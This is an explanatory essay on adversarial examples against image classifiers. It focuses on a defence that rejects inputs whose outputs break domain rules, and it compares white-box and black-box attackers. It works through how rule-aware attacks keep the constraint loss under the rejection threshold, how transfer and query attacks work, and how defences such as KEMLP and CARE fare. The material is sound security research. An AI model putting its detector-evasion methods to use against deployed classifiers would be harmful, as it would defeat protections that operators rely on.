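# White-box and black-box attacks on defences that rely on domain knowledge the attacker lacks

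## What attackers can know about a model and its defence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, e-mails into spam and ordinary mail, or phone applications into malware and harmless software. Most classifiers today learn from examples, and an attacker can fool them with small, deliberate changes to an input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute these changes for neural networks, and the field has grown quickly since.

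One family of defences checks a classifier's answers against facts about the subject matter. If the facts include "every cat is an animal" and the classifier answers "cat" but not "animal", the defence rejects the input. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) built a defence of this type in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*. "White-box" attackers, who knew the model and the rules, did far more damage to it than "black-box" attackers, who had to work from a model of their own. These two terms combine several kinds of knowledge that an attacker can have or lack separately.

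### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes its input as a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network passes the numbers through layers of connected computing units, and each connection multiplies the value it carries by a number called a weight. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. The network's last layer produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, which is then converted to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples, called the training data.

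In single-label classification, the network assigns each input one class. It usually squashes the logits with softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1, so a higher score for "cat" means lower scores elsewhere. In multi-label classification, a photograph can belong to "cat", "animal" and "indoors" at once. The network squashes each logit separately, and every class that scores above a cut-off, typically 0.5, counts as present. Melacci and colleagues point out that nothing in this setup enforces relationships between the classes. The network can output "cat" without "animal", or no class at all.

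An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ, where x is an ordinary input and δ is a change that makes the classifier get it wrong. Researchers set a bound, ε, on the size of δ, because otherwise the attacker could just replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a bus. They often measure size as straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as Melacci and colleagues did. The bound stands in for whatever the attacker must preserve, which for pictures is how they look to a person. Malware must keep its malicious behaviour, as Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*.

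A toy classifier shows how an attacker finds δ. It takes three numbers between 0 and 1 and computes the logit

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.2,

and it answers "cat" when z is above zero, which corresponds to a score above 0.5. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) gives z = 0.6 and a score of 0.65, so the answer is "cat". Now let the attacker change the input by a length of at most ε = 0.3. The slopes of z with respect to the three inputs are 2, −1 and 2. This list of slopes is the gradient, and it points in the direction in which z rises fastest. The attacker goes the opposite way, as far as the bound allows: δ = (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2), which has a length of exactly 0.3. The new input is (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), z falls to −0.3, the score falls to 0.43, and the cat is gone.

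An attacker who did not know the weights might darken everything evenly. Lowering each number by 0.173 also uses up the permitted length of 0.3, but z only drops to 0.08 and the answer stays "cat".

Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients differ from one input to the next. Attackers either take a single step using the initial gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method, or take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. The standard multi-step method is projected gradient descent, which moves the input back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. Melacci and colleagues used it with 50 steps per attack.

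When images can have many labels, the attacker has more classes to target. A photograph of a cat has several correct classes the attacker could suppress and many wrong ones the attacker could switch on. Melacci and colleagues' attack starts with the easiest targets, lowering the score of the lowest-scoring correct class and raising that of the highest-scoring wrong class. Once it has pushed those far enough, it moves on to others. Relationships between classes make the attack harder. If the attacker turns on "cat" but not "animal", the result is a combination of labels that no real photograph should have.

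*Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that multi-label attacks have received much less attention than single-label ones. Eight of the nine attack algorithms in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) were adaptations of single-label methods.

### What there is to know

Five items matter for an attack on a classifier that has a defence around it.

- The architecture. Developers often start from a public network (Melacci and colleagues started from one called ResNet50), so an outsider may be able to guess it.
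- The weights. Whoever has them can compute exact gradients, as in the toy example.
- The training data, or failing that, other data from the same source. Similar data are enough for training a substitute model, a network of the attacker's own that stands in for the target.
- The existence of the defence and its settings. An attacker who does not know that the system can refuse inputs has no reason to avoid refusal.
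- The defender's domain knowledge, meaning the particular facts that the defender has written down and checks.

An attacker may be able to send inputs to the target and read its answers without knowing anything on the list, so Vassilev and colleagues class query access as a capability, not as knowledge.

Sources differ on how much of this list a white-box attacker knows. Grosse and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but their definition doesn't include the defence. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and white-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which use what the attacker knows about the defence. Melacci and colleagues use the broadest definition, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, the defence and the rules.

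"Black-box" is used even more loosely. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, it means that the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, perhaps with the ability to send queries. The black-box attacker in Melacci and colleagues' experiments knew much more, including the target's architecture, and had a substitute model trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. On two of the three datasets, the attacker also knew that the main classes, those of most interest to a user, are mutually exclusive, which was one of the defender's rules. Under the NIST taxonomy, most of this would count as "gray-box" knowledge, the category for everything between white-box and black-box. The taxonomy's examples include knowing the architecture but not the weights, and having data distributed like the training data. None of the examples involves facts about the domain that the defender has written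 down.

The table sets the two attackers in Melacci and colleagues' experiments beside two others that the standard terms have no good name for.

| | White-box, Melacci and colleagues | Black-box, Melacci and colleagues | Weights without rules | Rules without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | yes | yes | yes | perhaps |
| Weights | yes | no | yes | no |
| Data | not needed | similar data | not needed | similar data |
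| Existence of the defence | yes | no | perhaps | yes |
| Rules | yes | at most one | no | yes |

The cases in the last two columns are both plausible. A company might publish a network's weights but keep its rule file on its own server. An attacker could then compute perfect gradients for the network and still violate a rule they didn't know existed. The reverse case is at least as plausible, because rules about the world, such as that cats are animals, are often common knowledge. An attacker may know every such rule without knowing the network's weights.

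A rule-aware attack includes the defender's rules in what it optimises, and a rule-blind attack does not. Either can be run with or without the model's weights. Melacci and colleagues used the label "white-box" for attacks that used both the weights and the rules, for standard single-label attacks that used the target's gradients but ignored the rules, and for Square, which ignores the rules and needs only the target's scores. They themselves describe Square as a black-box attack.

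### Transfer, query and adaptive attacks

An attacker without the target's weights needs another way to work out how to change an input so that the target misclassifies it. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses its weights to compute adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. This requires suitable data and computing power. It can work without any queries to the target, though some attackers use the target's answers to train the substitute. Transfer attacks work because different models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues report that the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity are the two main influences on how well an attack transfers.

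A query attack uses the target's outputs to work out how to change the input. Suppose the toy classifier above sits behind a web page that shows its score. The attacker can convert the score back into z, raise x₁ by 0.1, and see z go up by 0.2, so the slope is 2. One query for the starting point and one for each of the three inputs give the whole gradient, with no knowledge of the weights. Images take many more queries, because even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a real network's slopes change as the input changes. Better methods need fewer queries, typically under 1,000 for recent ones according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some of them work even when the target returns only its final label, by searching along the boundary where the label changes.

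Unlike either of these methods, an adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in place, so the attacker must know, or correctly guess, how that defence works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another bypassed thirteen published defences by designing a new attack for each.

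Grosse and colleagues' work is an early example of this pattern. They trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs and found that it caught inputs from a black-box attack more often than inputs computed with access to the model. However, they added in a footnote that later work had shown that their approach was vulnerable to attacks that use heavier optimisation.

An attacker adapts to a rule-based defence by including the rules in the attack's calculation. In *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, an earlier version of their paper, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) followed two attacks on one photograph of an albatross. The attack that ignored the rules changed the model's answer to "ostrich", but it also raised the constraint loss, a measure of how badly the outputs violate the rules, above the level at which the defence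 rejects an input, so the defence caught it. The attack that used the rules also reached "ostrich" and broke the rules at first, but it then brought the constraint loss back below that level while keeping the wrong answer, so the defence accepted the image. In both cases the change to the picture was practically invisible. A single photograph shows only that such an attack can succeed, not how often it does.

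### Accuracy under attack and the gap

The measure is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs that the system handles correctly. If the system can refuse inputs, refusing an adversarial example counts as correct. For example, if an attacker alters 1,000 photographs and the system labels 500 correctly, refuses 300, and mislabels 200, its accuracy under attack is 80%.

The gap is accuracy under black-box attack minus accuracy under white-box attack, at the same permitted size of change. Melacci and colleagues trained one of their classifiers of animal photographs with the rules and also let it refuse inputs. At ε = 0.5, its accuracy was 98.3% under their black-box attack and 60.7% under their white-box attack, a gap of 37.6 percentage points.

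This way of counting makes the same classifier appear to do better under black-box attack than on unaltered photographs, where it scored only 93.2%. Rejecting a photograph counts as a success if it was altered but as a mistake if it wasn't.

The white-box attacker had the weights and knew about the defence and its rules, while the black-box attacker had no weights, did not know about the defence and held at most one rule. The 37.6-point difference therefore can't be attributed to keeping the rules from the attacker alone. How much each factor contributed can't be determined from this difference, but quite possibly most of it comes from the weights, which matter in an attack on any classifier, defended or not.

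### The open question

Melacci and colleagues argued that attackers in many practical settings are unlikely to have the domain knowledge. They left open the challenge of developing practical black-box attacks "able to infer and exploit such knowledge to bypass our defense mechanism". They assumed that attackers would lack the knowledge but did not show it, and cryptographers have long been wary of defences that depend on the opponent not knowing how they work.

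An attacker who infers a defender's rule still needs a way to exploit it. One rule for the animal photographs is, roughly, that a black-and-white bird that swims and does not fly is a penguin. An attacker might infer this from common knowledge. To use it, the attacker also needs a substitute model that scores "bird", "swims" and "flies", and whose scores change much as the defender's do when the picture changes. Otherwise an altered picture that satisfies the rule on the substitute may still break it on the target. The black-box attack by Melacci and colleagues left the rules out and did not try to infer or exploit them.

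## Rules about the domain as a detector of attacks

Melacci and colleagues use the defender's rules at two points. During training, the rules push the network towards answers that fit together. Once the network is in use, the same rules supply the constraint loss that decides whether the system refuses an input. Their own small example has four classes (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules:

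- A cat is an animal.
- A motorbike is a vehicle.
- A vehicle is not an animal.
- Every picture shows at least one of the four.

### Turning rules into a number

A logical rule is either true or false, but a network gives scores between 0 and 1, so the defender has to turn the rules into arithmetic. Melacci and colleagues use the product T-norm. A T-norm is a function that extends "and" to values between true and false, and the product T-norm does this by multiplying. If "cat" scores 0.9 and "indoors" scores 0.5, then "cat and indoors" scores 0.45. "Not" becomes subtraction from 1, so "not indoors" also scores 0.5.

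The other connectives follow from these two. "Cat implies animal" fails in only one case, a cat that is not an animal. The degree of failure is therefore the score for "cat" times the score for "not animal". Writing f_A for the network's score for class A, this gives

penalty for "A implies B" = f_A × (1 − f_B).

The penalty is 0 when the network's output is 0 for A or 1 for B, and it is 1 when the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. By the same method, the penalty for "vehicle implies not animal" is f_vehicle × f_animal. The rule that at least one of the four classes is present is broken only when all four are absent, so its penalty is the product of the four values 1 − f.

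The constraint loss, written φ, is a weighted sum of the penalties:

φ = μ₁ × penalty₁ + μ₂ × penalty₂ + …

Each weight μ is how much the defender cares about that rule. The table shows the loss for three inputs, with all the weights set to 1. One input is an unaltered photograph of a motorbike. The others are altered versions that the classifier labels "cat", one from a rule-blind attack and one from a rule-aware attack. The scores are invented for illustration.

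| | Clean motorbike | Rule-blind fake cat | Rule-aware fake cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (cat, animal, motorbike, vehicle) | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Cat implies animal | 0.019 | 0.720 | 0.090 |
| Motorbike implies vehicle | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Vehicle implies not animal | 0.029 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| At least one class | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
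| Constraint loss | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

If the defender refuses every input with a loss above 0.3, it refuses only the rule-blind fake. Most of that fake's loss comes from a single rule, because the attack raised "cat" and left "animal" low. The rule-aware attack raised both and also lowered "vehicle". The resulting fake has about three times the loss of the clean photograph, but the defender accepts it because the loss is below 0.3.

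The rule sets in the experiments were larger. ANIMALS, a collection of photographs of seven kinds of animal, has 16 if-then rules that link the animals to 26 features such as hair, hooves and long legs. Melacci and colleagues took these rules from a benchmark by P. H. Winston. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, the rules link 100 narrow classes to 20 broad ones. For example, a beaver is an aquatic mammal, and an aquatic mammal is a beaver, dolphin, otter, seal or whale. In PASCAL-Part, the rules link objects to their parts, so a motorbike implies a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle.

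The motorbike rule is easy to satisfy because it joins the four parts with "or". If "motorbike" scores 0.9 and all four parts score 0.1, the penalty is 0.59. Raising "wheel" alone to 0.9 lowers it to 0.07. If the rule required all four parts, the same change would leave the penalty at about 0.9. For this reason, Melacci and colleagues expect rules with "and" in their conclusions to catch more attacks, though they add that this depends on what the trained network does.

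### Training with the rules and refusing inputs

In training, the network minimises the sum of two quantities:

error on the labelled examples + λ × average constraint loss on the training examples.

λ sets how much weight the rules get in training. The constraint loss needs no labels, because one can check whether a model that predicts "cat" also predicts "animal" without knowing what the picture shows, so the rules are most useful where labels are scarce. In the experiments, only 30% of the training pictures had labels, and on ANIMALS even those pictures lacked 90% of their labels. With complete labels, the rules would add nothing to training, since the labels already contain every relationship between the classes, but the rules could still be used to check new inputs.

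Melacci and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation. Training with the rules made answers on unaltered photographs more consistent with those rules. On unaltered test photographs, the average constraint loss of their stronger network fell from 0.38 to 0.09 on ANIMALS and from 2.45 to 0.84 on PASCAL-Part. On PASCAL-Part, therefore, the network's answers broke the rules quite a lot even for ordinary photographs.

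The detector relies on the fact that training enforces the rules only softly and only on the training pictures, so the network may break them on other inputs. The constraint loss should be low on inputs like the training data, and it may be high on inputs unlike any of it. The loss can therefore reveal an attack that makes a picture unlike the training data. This requires no training on attacks, and the check adds almost no computation when the classifier already computes all the scores.

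To set the rejection threshold, the defender needs clean examples that the network did not train on. Melacci and colleagues computed the constraint loss on such a validation set and chose a threshold that refuses about 10% of it, which means roughly one honest user in ten gets no answer. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also refuse more honest users. They tried thresholds from 100,000 times smaller to 100,000 times larger and found the chosen one a reasonable compromise on ANIMALS.

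A threshold on the sum of violations also lets the attacker break the rules up to a limit. In the four-class example, any combination of violations that adds up to less than 0.3 passes. When clean pictures break the rules a lot, as on PASCAL-Part, the defender has to set a high threshold. Melacci and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each rule, with tighter limits on the important ones, but their experiments used the single sum.

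### The attack and its rule term

A rule-aware attacker has to change the answer and also keep the constraint loss down. Melacci and colleagues combine the two aims in one formula. Among all altered inputs x′ within distance ε of the original, the attacker looks for the one that makes this as small as possible:

max(l_p, −κ) − min(l_n, κ) + α × φ(x′).

Here l_p is the logit of the lowest-scoring correct class, which the attack pushes down, and l_n is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, which it pushes up. κ is a cap beyond which pushing further does not improve the attacker's objective. The last term is the constraint loss multiplied by a coefficient α. The attack is rule-blind when α is zero, because the term disappears, and rule-aware when α is positive.

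The four-class example shows the effect of the switch. Suppose the attack targets only two logits, to lower "motorbike" and raise "cat", and κ is 2. For the clean photograph, these logits are 2.9 and −3.9, so the first two terms add up to 6.8. In both fakes the two logits have passed the cap, so the terms add up to −2 − 2 = −4, the lowest possible value. With α = 0 the fakes are therefore tied, and nothing steers the attack towards the one that the defence would accept. With α = 1 the rule-blind fake scores −3.09 and the rule-aware fake −3.77, so the attack moves towards the rule-aware fake.

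The cap also explains why the rule-aware attack on the albatross photograph first violated the rules and then corrected the violations. The logits dominate the formula until they pass the cap, after which the attack can improve only the constraint loss.

The product T-norm gives the constraint loss a gradient, which the defender needs to train the network. An attacker who has the weights and the rules can follow the same gradient to get past the check.

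In the formula, the two kinds of attack differ only in α, but in the experiments they also differed in the cap and in the attacker's access to the weights. The white-box attacks used α = 0.1 on ANIMALS and α = 1 on PASCAL-Part, with κ = 2. The black-box attacks used α = 0 and no cap, so they kept pushing the logits for as long as they ran.

### Attacks that satisfy the rules by accident

An attack that ignores the rules can still pass the check. One cause is what Melacci and colleagues call pairing. Suppose a developer wired the network so that its "animal" score always equalled the highest score among cat, dog and the other animals. The rule "cat implies animal" would then hold on every input. If an attacker got the network to misclassify an input as a cat, the network would also classify it as an animal, so the rule would never detect an attack.

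Their definition compares two averages. One is the constraint loss over the training data, L. The other is the loss over a set of points, H, spread evenly around the region where the data lie. The network is strongly paired with respect to the rules if

|φ(H) − φ(L)| ≈ 0.

A good rule-based detector needs a network that obeys the rules on real data and breaks them elsewhere. If the average loss for breaking the rules is 0.08 on the data, a threshold can separate real data from points just outside it when their average loss is 0.9, but not when it is 0.09. This is also why Melacci and colleagues prefer soft enforcement, which ties the classes together less tightly than hard constraints would.

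Pairing occurred on CIFAR-100, where altered pictures often had high scores for both a wrong narrow class and the broad class it belongs to, such as "shark" and "fish". A plausible reason is that the two classes nearly always occur together in the training data, so the network learned to detect them from the same visual cues.

The definition has a weakness, because it concerns averages while an attacker needs only one suitable point. A network's outputs can break the rules at most points away from the data, yet there can still be small regions where a wrong answer satisfies them all. APGD-CE, a form of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size and restarts several times, found such regions on ANIMALS without using the rules.

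The other accident is that an if-then rule holds automatically when its "if" part is false. Suppose an attack drives all four scores in the small example down to 0.05. The three if-then rules together add only 0.10 to the loss, because no class is present for them to apply to. The rule that at least one class must hold adds 0.81, for a total of 0.91. Without that rule, an attacker could make the network find no class for a cat and still pass the check. Melacci and colleagues advise giving more weight to rules that require some class to be present. In their experiments, most rules had a weight of 1, and the rule requiring the network to choose a main class had a weight of 10.

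The direction of a rule matters for the same reason. All 16 if-then rules for ANIMALS run from features to a conclusion, and none runs from an animal to its features. One rule is that a black bird with long legs and a long neck that doesn't fly is an ostrich. An attack that makes the network predict "ostrich" can't break this rule, because "ostrich" is its conclusion. If the original photograph showed an albatross, the attack can still break another rule, that a bird which is a good flier is an albatross. If the attack lowers "albatross" to 0.05 but leaves "bird" at 0.95 and "good flier" at 0.9, the penalty is 0.81. Lowering "good flier" to 0.05 as well cuts the penalty to 0.05. As far as these two rules go, the attacker doesn't have to give the network any evidence of long legs.

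### Auxiliary classes that the user never sees

Many classifiers give the user a single label, which leaves no other output to check it against. Melacci and colleagues address this by dividing the classes into two groups. The main classes are mutually exclusive, and the user sees the result for them. The auxiliary classes are hidden from the user and serve only to evaluate the rules. On ANIMALS, a user would learn which of the seven animals a photograph shows, while the system would also compute scores for the 26 features and reject the photograph if the scores didn't fit the rules.

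From outside, this looks like an ordinary single-label classifier that sometimes gives no answer. An attacker who reads its scores sees "ostrich" go up but can't see what happens to "good flier". That makes the repair in the previous example harder, even for someone who knows the rule. An attacker with all the weights can also compute the hidden scores, but can't tell from an unnamed output alone that it stands for "good flier".

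Hidden classes make more work for the defender, who has to train the network on classes that no user asked for and find at least some labelled examples of them. In a multi-label system the user wants all the scores anyway, so the check adds almost no work.

### Rules about outputs and rules about inputs

All these rules concern the classifier's outputs, and only those outputs can be inconsistent. The photograph itself breaks no rule, because almost any grid of pixel values is a valid image.

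In other fields the input itself has to obey rules. A record of network traffic, for example, may list a connection's protocol, packet count, byte count and flags. A connection can't carry fewer bytes than its packet headers take up, and a UDP connection can't have flags that exist only in TCP. An attacker who changes these fields as freely as pixels will soon produce a record of traffic that no computer could send.

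Anyone can check an input rule by looking at the record, without the defender's model. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore satisfy it exactly, for instance by correcting the byte count after every step of the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the rules may be able to work them out from enough valid traffic, since valid traffic obeys them. To use an output rule, an attacker also needs the defender's scores or a good substitute for them.

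A broken input rule proves that something is wrong with the record, whereas a broken output rule may only mean that the network made a mistake without being attacked, so checking output rules requires a threshold. An attack that depends on impossible traffic would fail even if nobody checked for it. Even the image attack that doesn't take the domain rules into account follows one simple input rule, since Melacci and colleagues keep every altered pixel between 0 and 1.

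### Several models joined by rules

In the defence described so far, one network produces all the scores, so a change to the picture that alters the "cat" score may well alter the "animal" score too. Another design uses a separate model for each fact. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, KEMLP, which recognises 12 types of German traffic sign. A main network classifies the sign, and 18 auxiliary models detect particular borders and contents, such as an octagonal shape or a downward arrow. Before the picture reaches an auxiliary model, conventional image-processing software removes everything except the border or the outline of the symbol.

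KEMLP joins the models with two types of rule. Permissive rules run from evidence to the sign: if the shape is an octagon, it is a stop sign. Preventative rules run from the sign to evidence it must have: if it is a stop sign, the shape is an octagon. Every model gets a weight, and the system answers "stop sign" if this sum is above zero:

b + w(2s − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ).

Here s is 1 if the main network reports a stop sign and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a constant. Each sᵢ is 1 if a permissive model finds its evidence, and each sⱼ is 1 if a preventative model does. In a simple example, b is 0, the main network has a weight of 1, and two octagon detectors, one permissive and one preventative, each have a weight of 2. An attacker alters a speed limit sign so that the main network reports a stop sign. Neither detector finds an octagon, so the sum is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the system decides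 that the sign isn't a stop sign. KEMLP thus overrules a suspicious answer, whereas the method of Melacci and colleagues would reject the input.

The main network was right on more than 99% of clean pictures, so ordinary training would have given it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore added training examples in which they flipped the main network's answer at random, which forced the system to rely on the other models as well. They also proved that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of auxiliary models grows, if those models are right often enough and make their errors independently. Independence is a strong assumption here, because an attacker who knows about the octagon detectors will try to fool them together with the main network.

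The evaluation did not include that attacker. Some parts of KEMLP have no gradient, so Gürel and colleagues decided against attacking the whole system and tested three other attacks. Their white-box attack used only the main network's weights. One black-box attack used a substitute with the same architecture and training data as the main network. The other trained its substitute on the labels that the complete system gave to the training pictures. None of the three included the rules or the auxiliary models in its optimisation.

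The table gives accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The main network here is the one without special training against attacks.

| Attack in Gürel and colleagues' test | Main network alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the main network | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Substitute for the main network | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Substitute trained on the whole system's answers | 60.5% | 76.2% |

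KEMLP helped in every case. It did 3.4 points worse in the last row than in the row above, but the main network alone did 7.5 points worse. The substitute therefore seems to have produced stronger attacks rather than picked up some of the rules.

The 7.8-point gap between white-box and black-box accuracy for KEMLP, with the substitute for the main network, is also hard to interpret. For each type of attack, Gürel and colleagues tried eleven proportions of flipped examples in training and reported the best result. The best proportion was 0.8 for the white-box tests and 0.2 for the black-box tests, so the two figures come from differently tuned systems. A real defender must choose one setting before knowing which attack is coming. The missing gradient also did not entirely rule out a stronger test, because query attacks need only the system's answers.

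Related work tries to prove how strong an attack a system of models and rules can withstand. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) describes attackers by how many of the models they attack. On one image dataset, its method could guarantee correct answers on more than 50% of inputs even with half of the models under attack, for changes of length up to 0.5.

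*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to larger problems. It has a main model and a set of "knowledge sensors", each of which predicts one attribute, such as whether an animal is furry. A Markov logic network combines their predictions. It attaches a weight to each logical rule and gives higher probability to combinations of answers that satisfy the heavier rules. Exact calculation becomes too slow as the number of predictions grows, so CARE approximates it with a second neural network, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

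The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the top answer has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, then no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64.

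Zhang and colleagues raised the share of inputs with a correct, guaranteed answer from 36.0% for the best earlier method to 61.8% on a dataset of animal photographs, at a radius of 2.0. For malicious PDF files, the share rose from 22.6% to 54.5% when the attacker could change up to seven features. On traffic signs, where earlier methods already reached 83.3%, it rose by only 1.1 points.

Inside the radius, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has all the weights and the full list of rules, so the defender gains nothing there by keeping the rules secret. Outside it, and for the 38.2% of animal photographs without a guarantee at that radius, the attacker's knowledge may still matter. Melacci and colleagues use a threshold that has no guarantee at any distance, and only experiments can show how well it withstands an attacker who knows the rules.

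## How large the gap was, and what caused it

Melacci and colleagues ran such experiments on three collections of photographs. On the animal photographs, an attack that used the model's weights but ignored the rules did most of the damage that their rule-aware attack did.

### How they tested the defence

| | ANIMALS | CIFAR-100 | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classes | 7 animals | 100 narrow classes | 20 objects |
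| Auxiliary classes | 26 features | 20 broad classes | 44 object parts |
| Training photographs | 5,808 | 40,000 | 7,072 |
| Test photographs | 1,243 | 10,000 | 1,515 |
| Largest change tried (ε) | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

Every classifier started from a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Melacci and colleagues trained only a new final layer in the "last-layer" classifiers. In the "fine-tuned" ones, they also retrained the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns. They trained both kinds with and without the rules, and tested them with and without the check on the constraint loss.

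The black-box attacker's substitute model had the same architecture as the target but was trained on different data. Melacci and colleagues don't say whether they used the rules to train it, but an attacker who lacks the rules could not have used them. All the attacks targeted only the main classes. They trained each classifier three times, attacked each trained version twice and averaged the scores.

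They call their own attack MKA, short for "multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack". Its white-box version is rule-aware and its black-box version is rule-blind. On ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, where each photograph has exactly one main class, they also ran four attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test suite for single-label classifiers. None of these uses the rules:

- APGD-CE raises the classifier's error as far as it can, without choosing a particular wrong class.
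- APGD-T uses the same kind of optimiser but aims at several wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that moves the photograph into a chosen wrong class.
- Square searches at random and needs only the classifier's scores.

Melacci and colleagues ran each of the four once with access to the target and once on the substitute.

### Results on ANIMALS

The table gives accuracy on ANIMALS under attack, in per cent, for changes of length up to 0.5. A refused adversarial photograph counts as correct.

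| Classifier | No attack | MKA, weights and rules | APGD-CE, weights | APGD-T, weights | MKA, substitute | APGD-CE, substitute | APGD-T, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer | 99.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 14.9 | 45.3 | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| Last-layer, with check | 91.8 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 97.0 | 85.6 | 53.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.6 | 25.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned, rule-trained | 99.1 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 18.0 | 76.7 | 57.5 | 88.8 |
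| Fine-tuned, with check | 92.7 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 99.6 |
| Fine-tuned, rule-trained, with check | 93.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 82.2 | 99.9 |

The last row is the full defence, and the difference between its two MKA figures is the 37.6-point gap. The table omits FAB-T and Square because every classifier with the check scored at least 99.7% against both.

Under the black-box MKA attack, training with the rules raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 51.2% to 76.7%, and adding the check raised it to 98.3%. Under the white-box attack, training with the rules added only 6.1 points and the check another 29.0, so the check still caught many fakes when the attacker knew every rule and was trying to satisfy them.

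The check lowered the rule-trained classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 99.1% to 93.2%, because it refused 5.9% of the photographs that the network had labelled correctly. If wrongly refusing a photograph is as bad as accepting a fake, the check does more good than harm against the white-box MKA attack only when more than about one photograph in six is an attack. That threshold is lower if accepting a fake is worse.

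Neural Rejection, a rival defence, uses no rules. It replaces the network's final layer with one whose scores fall as an input moves away from the training examples, and it rejects inputs with low scores. With Neural Rejection, the fine-tuned classifier scored 98.6% on ordinary photographs, the same as with no defence, but 37.3% against the white-box MKA attack, well below the 60.7% of the full rule-based defence.

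### Two changes at once

The two MKA attacks on the full defence differed in both the weights and the rules. Measuring the effect of the rules alone requires changing them while keeping the weights fixed. That takes four experiments, and Melacci and colleagues ran MKA in only two of them. The table shows the results for the full defence, with APGD-CE added where it fits.

| | Attack uses the rules | Attack ignores the rules |
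|---|---|---|
| **True weights** | MKA: 60.7% | MKA: not tested. APGD-CE: 66.6% |
| **Substitute model** | Not tested | MKA: 98.3%. APGD-CE: 82.2% |

The untested MKA attack in the top right would have been easy to run, because it is the white-box attack with α, the weight on the constraint loss, set to zero. If accuracy had stayed near 60.7%, knowing the rules would have been little help to an attacker who had the weights, whereas a rise to 90% would have meant it helped a lot.

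The empty cell in the bottom left matters more for the open question, because it describes an attacker who has worked out the rules but doesn't have the target's weights. This attacker needs a substitute model that predicts both the 26 features and the seven animals, and could use the rules to train it. These experiments don't show whether satisfying the rules on the substitute would also satisfy them on the target.

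The two MKA attacks also differed in that only the white-box version capped the logits. It isn't obvious which attacker this favoured. Without a cap, the attack can keep increasing confidence in the wrong answer, which may help that answer carry over from the substitute to the target. But continuing to push the two main classes apart does nothing to make the other scores consistent with the wrong answer.

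### What a rule-blind attack did with the true weights

APGD-CE partly fills the top right cell, since it uses the true weights but not the rules. It cut the accuracy of the full defence to 66.6%, only 5.9 points above the accuracy under the rule-aware attack. On the last-layer classifier with the check, it cut accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 49.8% for the rule-aware attack.

On ANIMALS, Melacci and colleagues tested five classifiers with the check, including two rule-trained last-layer versions that the table leaves out. APGD-CE beat the rule-aware MKA attack by 2.5 to 11.7 points on four of the five, but not on the full defence.

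Even that exception may be weak evidence about the rules. On the same fine-tuned, rule-trained network without the check, APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 51.1%, while APGD-T reduced it to 18.0%. APGD-CE therefore missed many changes that would have fooled the network, and a better rule-blind attack might have got below 60.7%.

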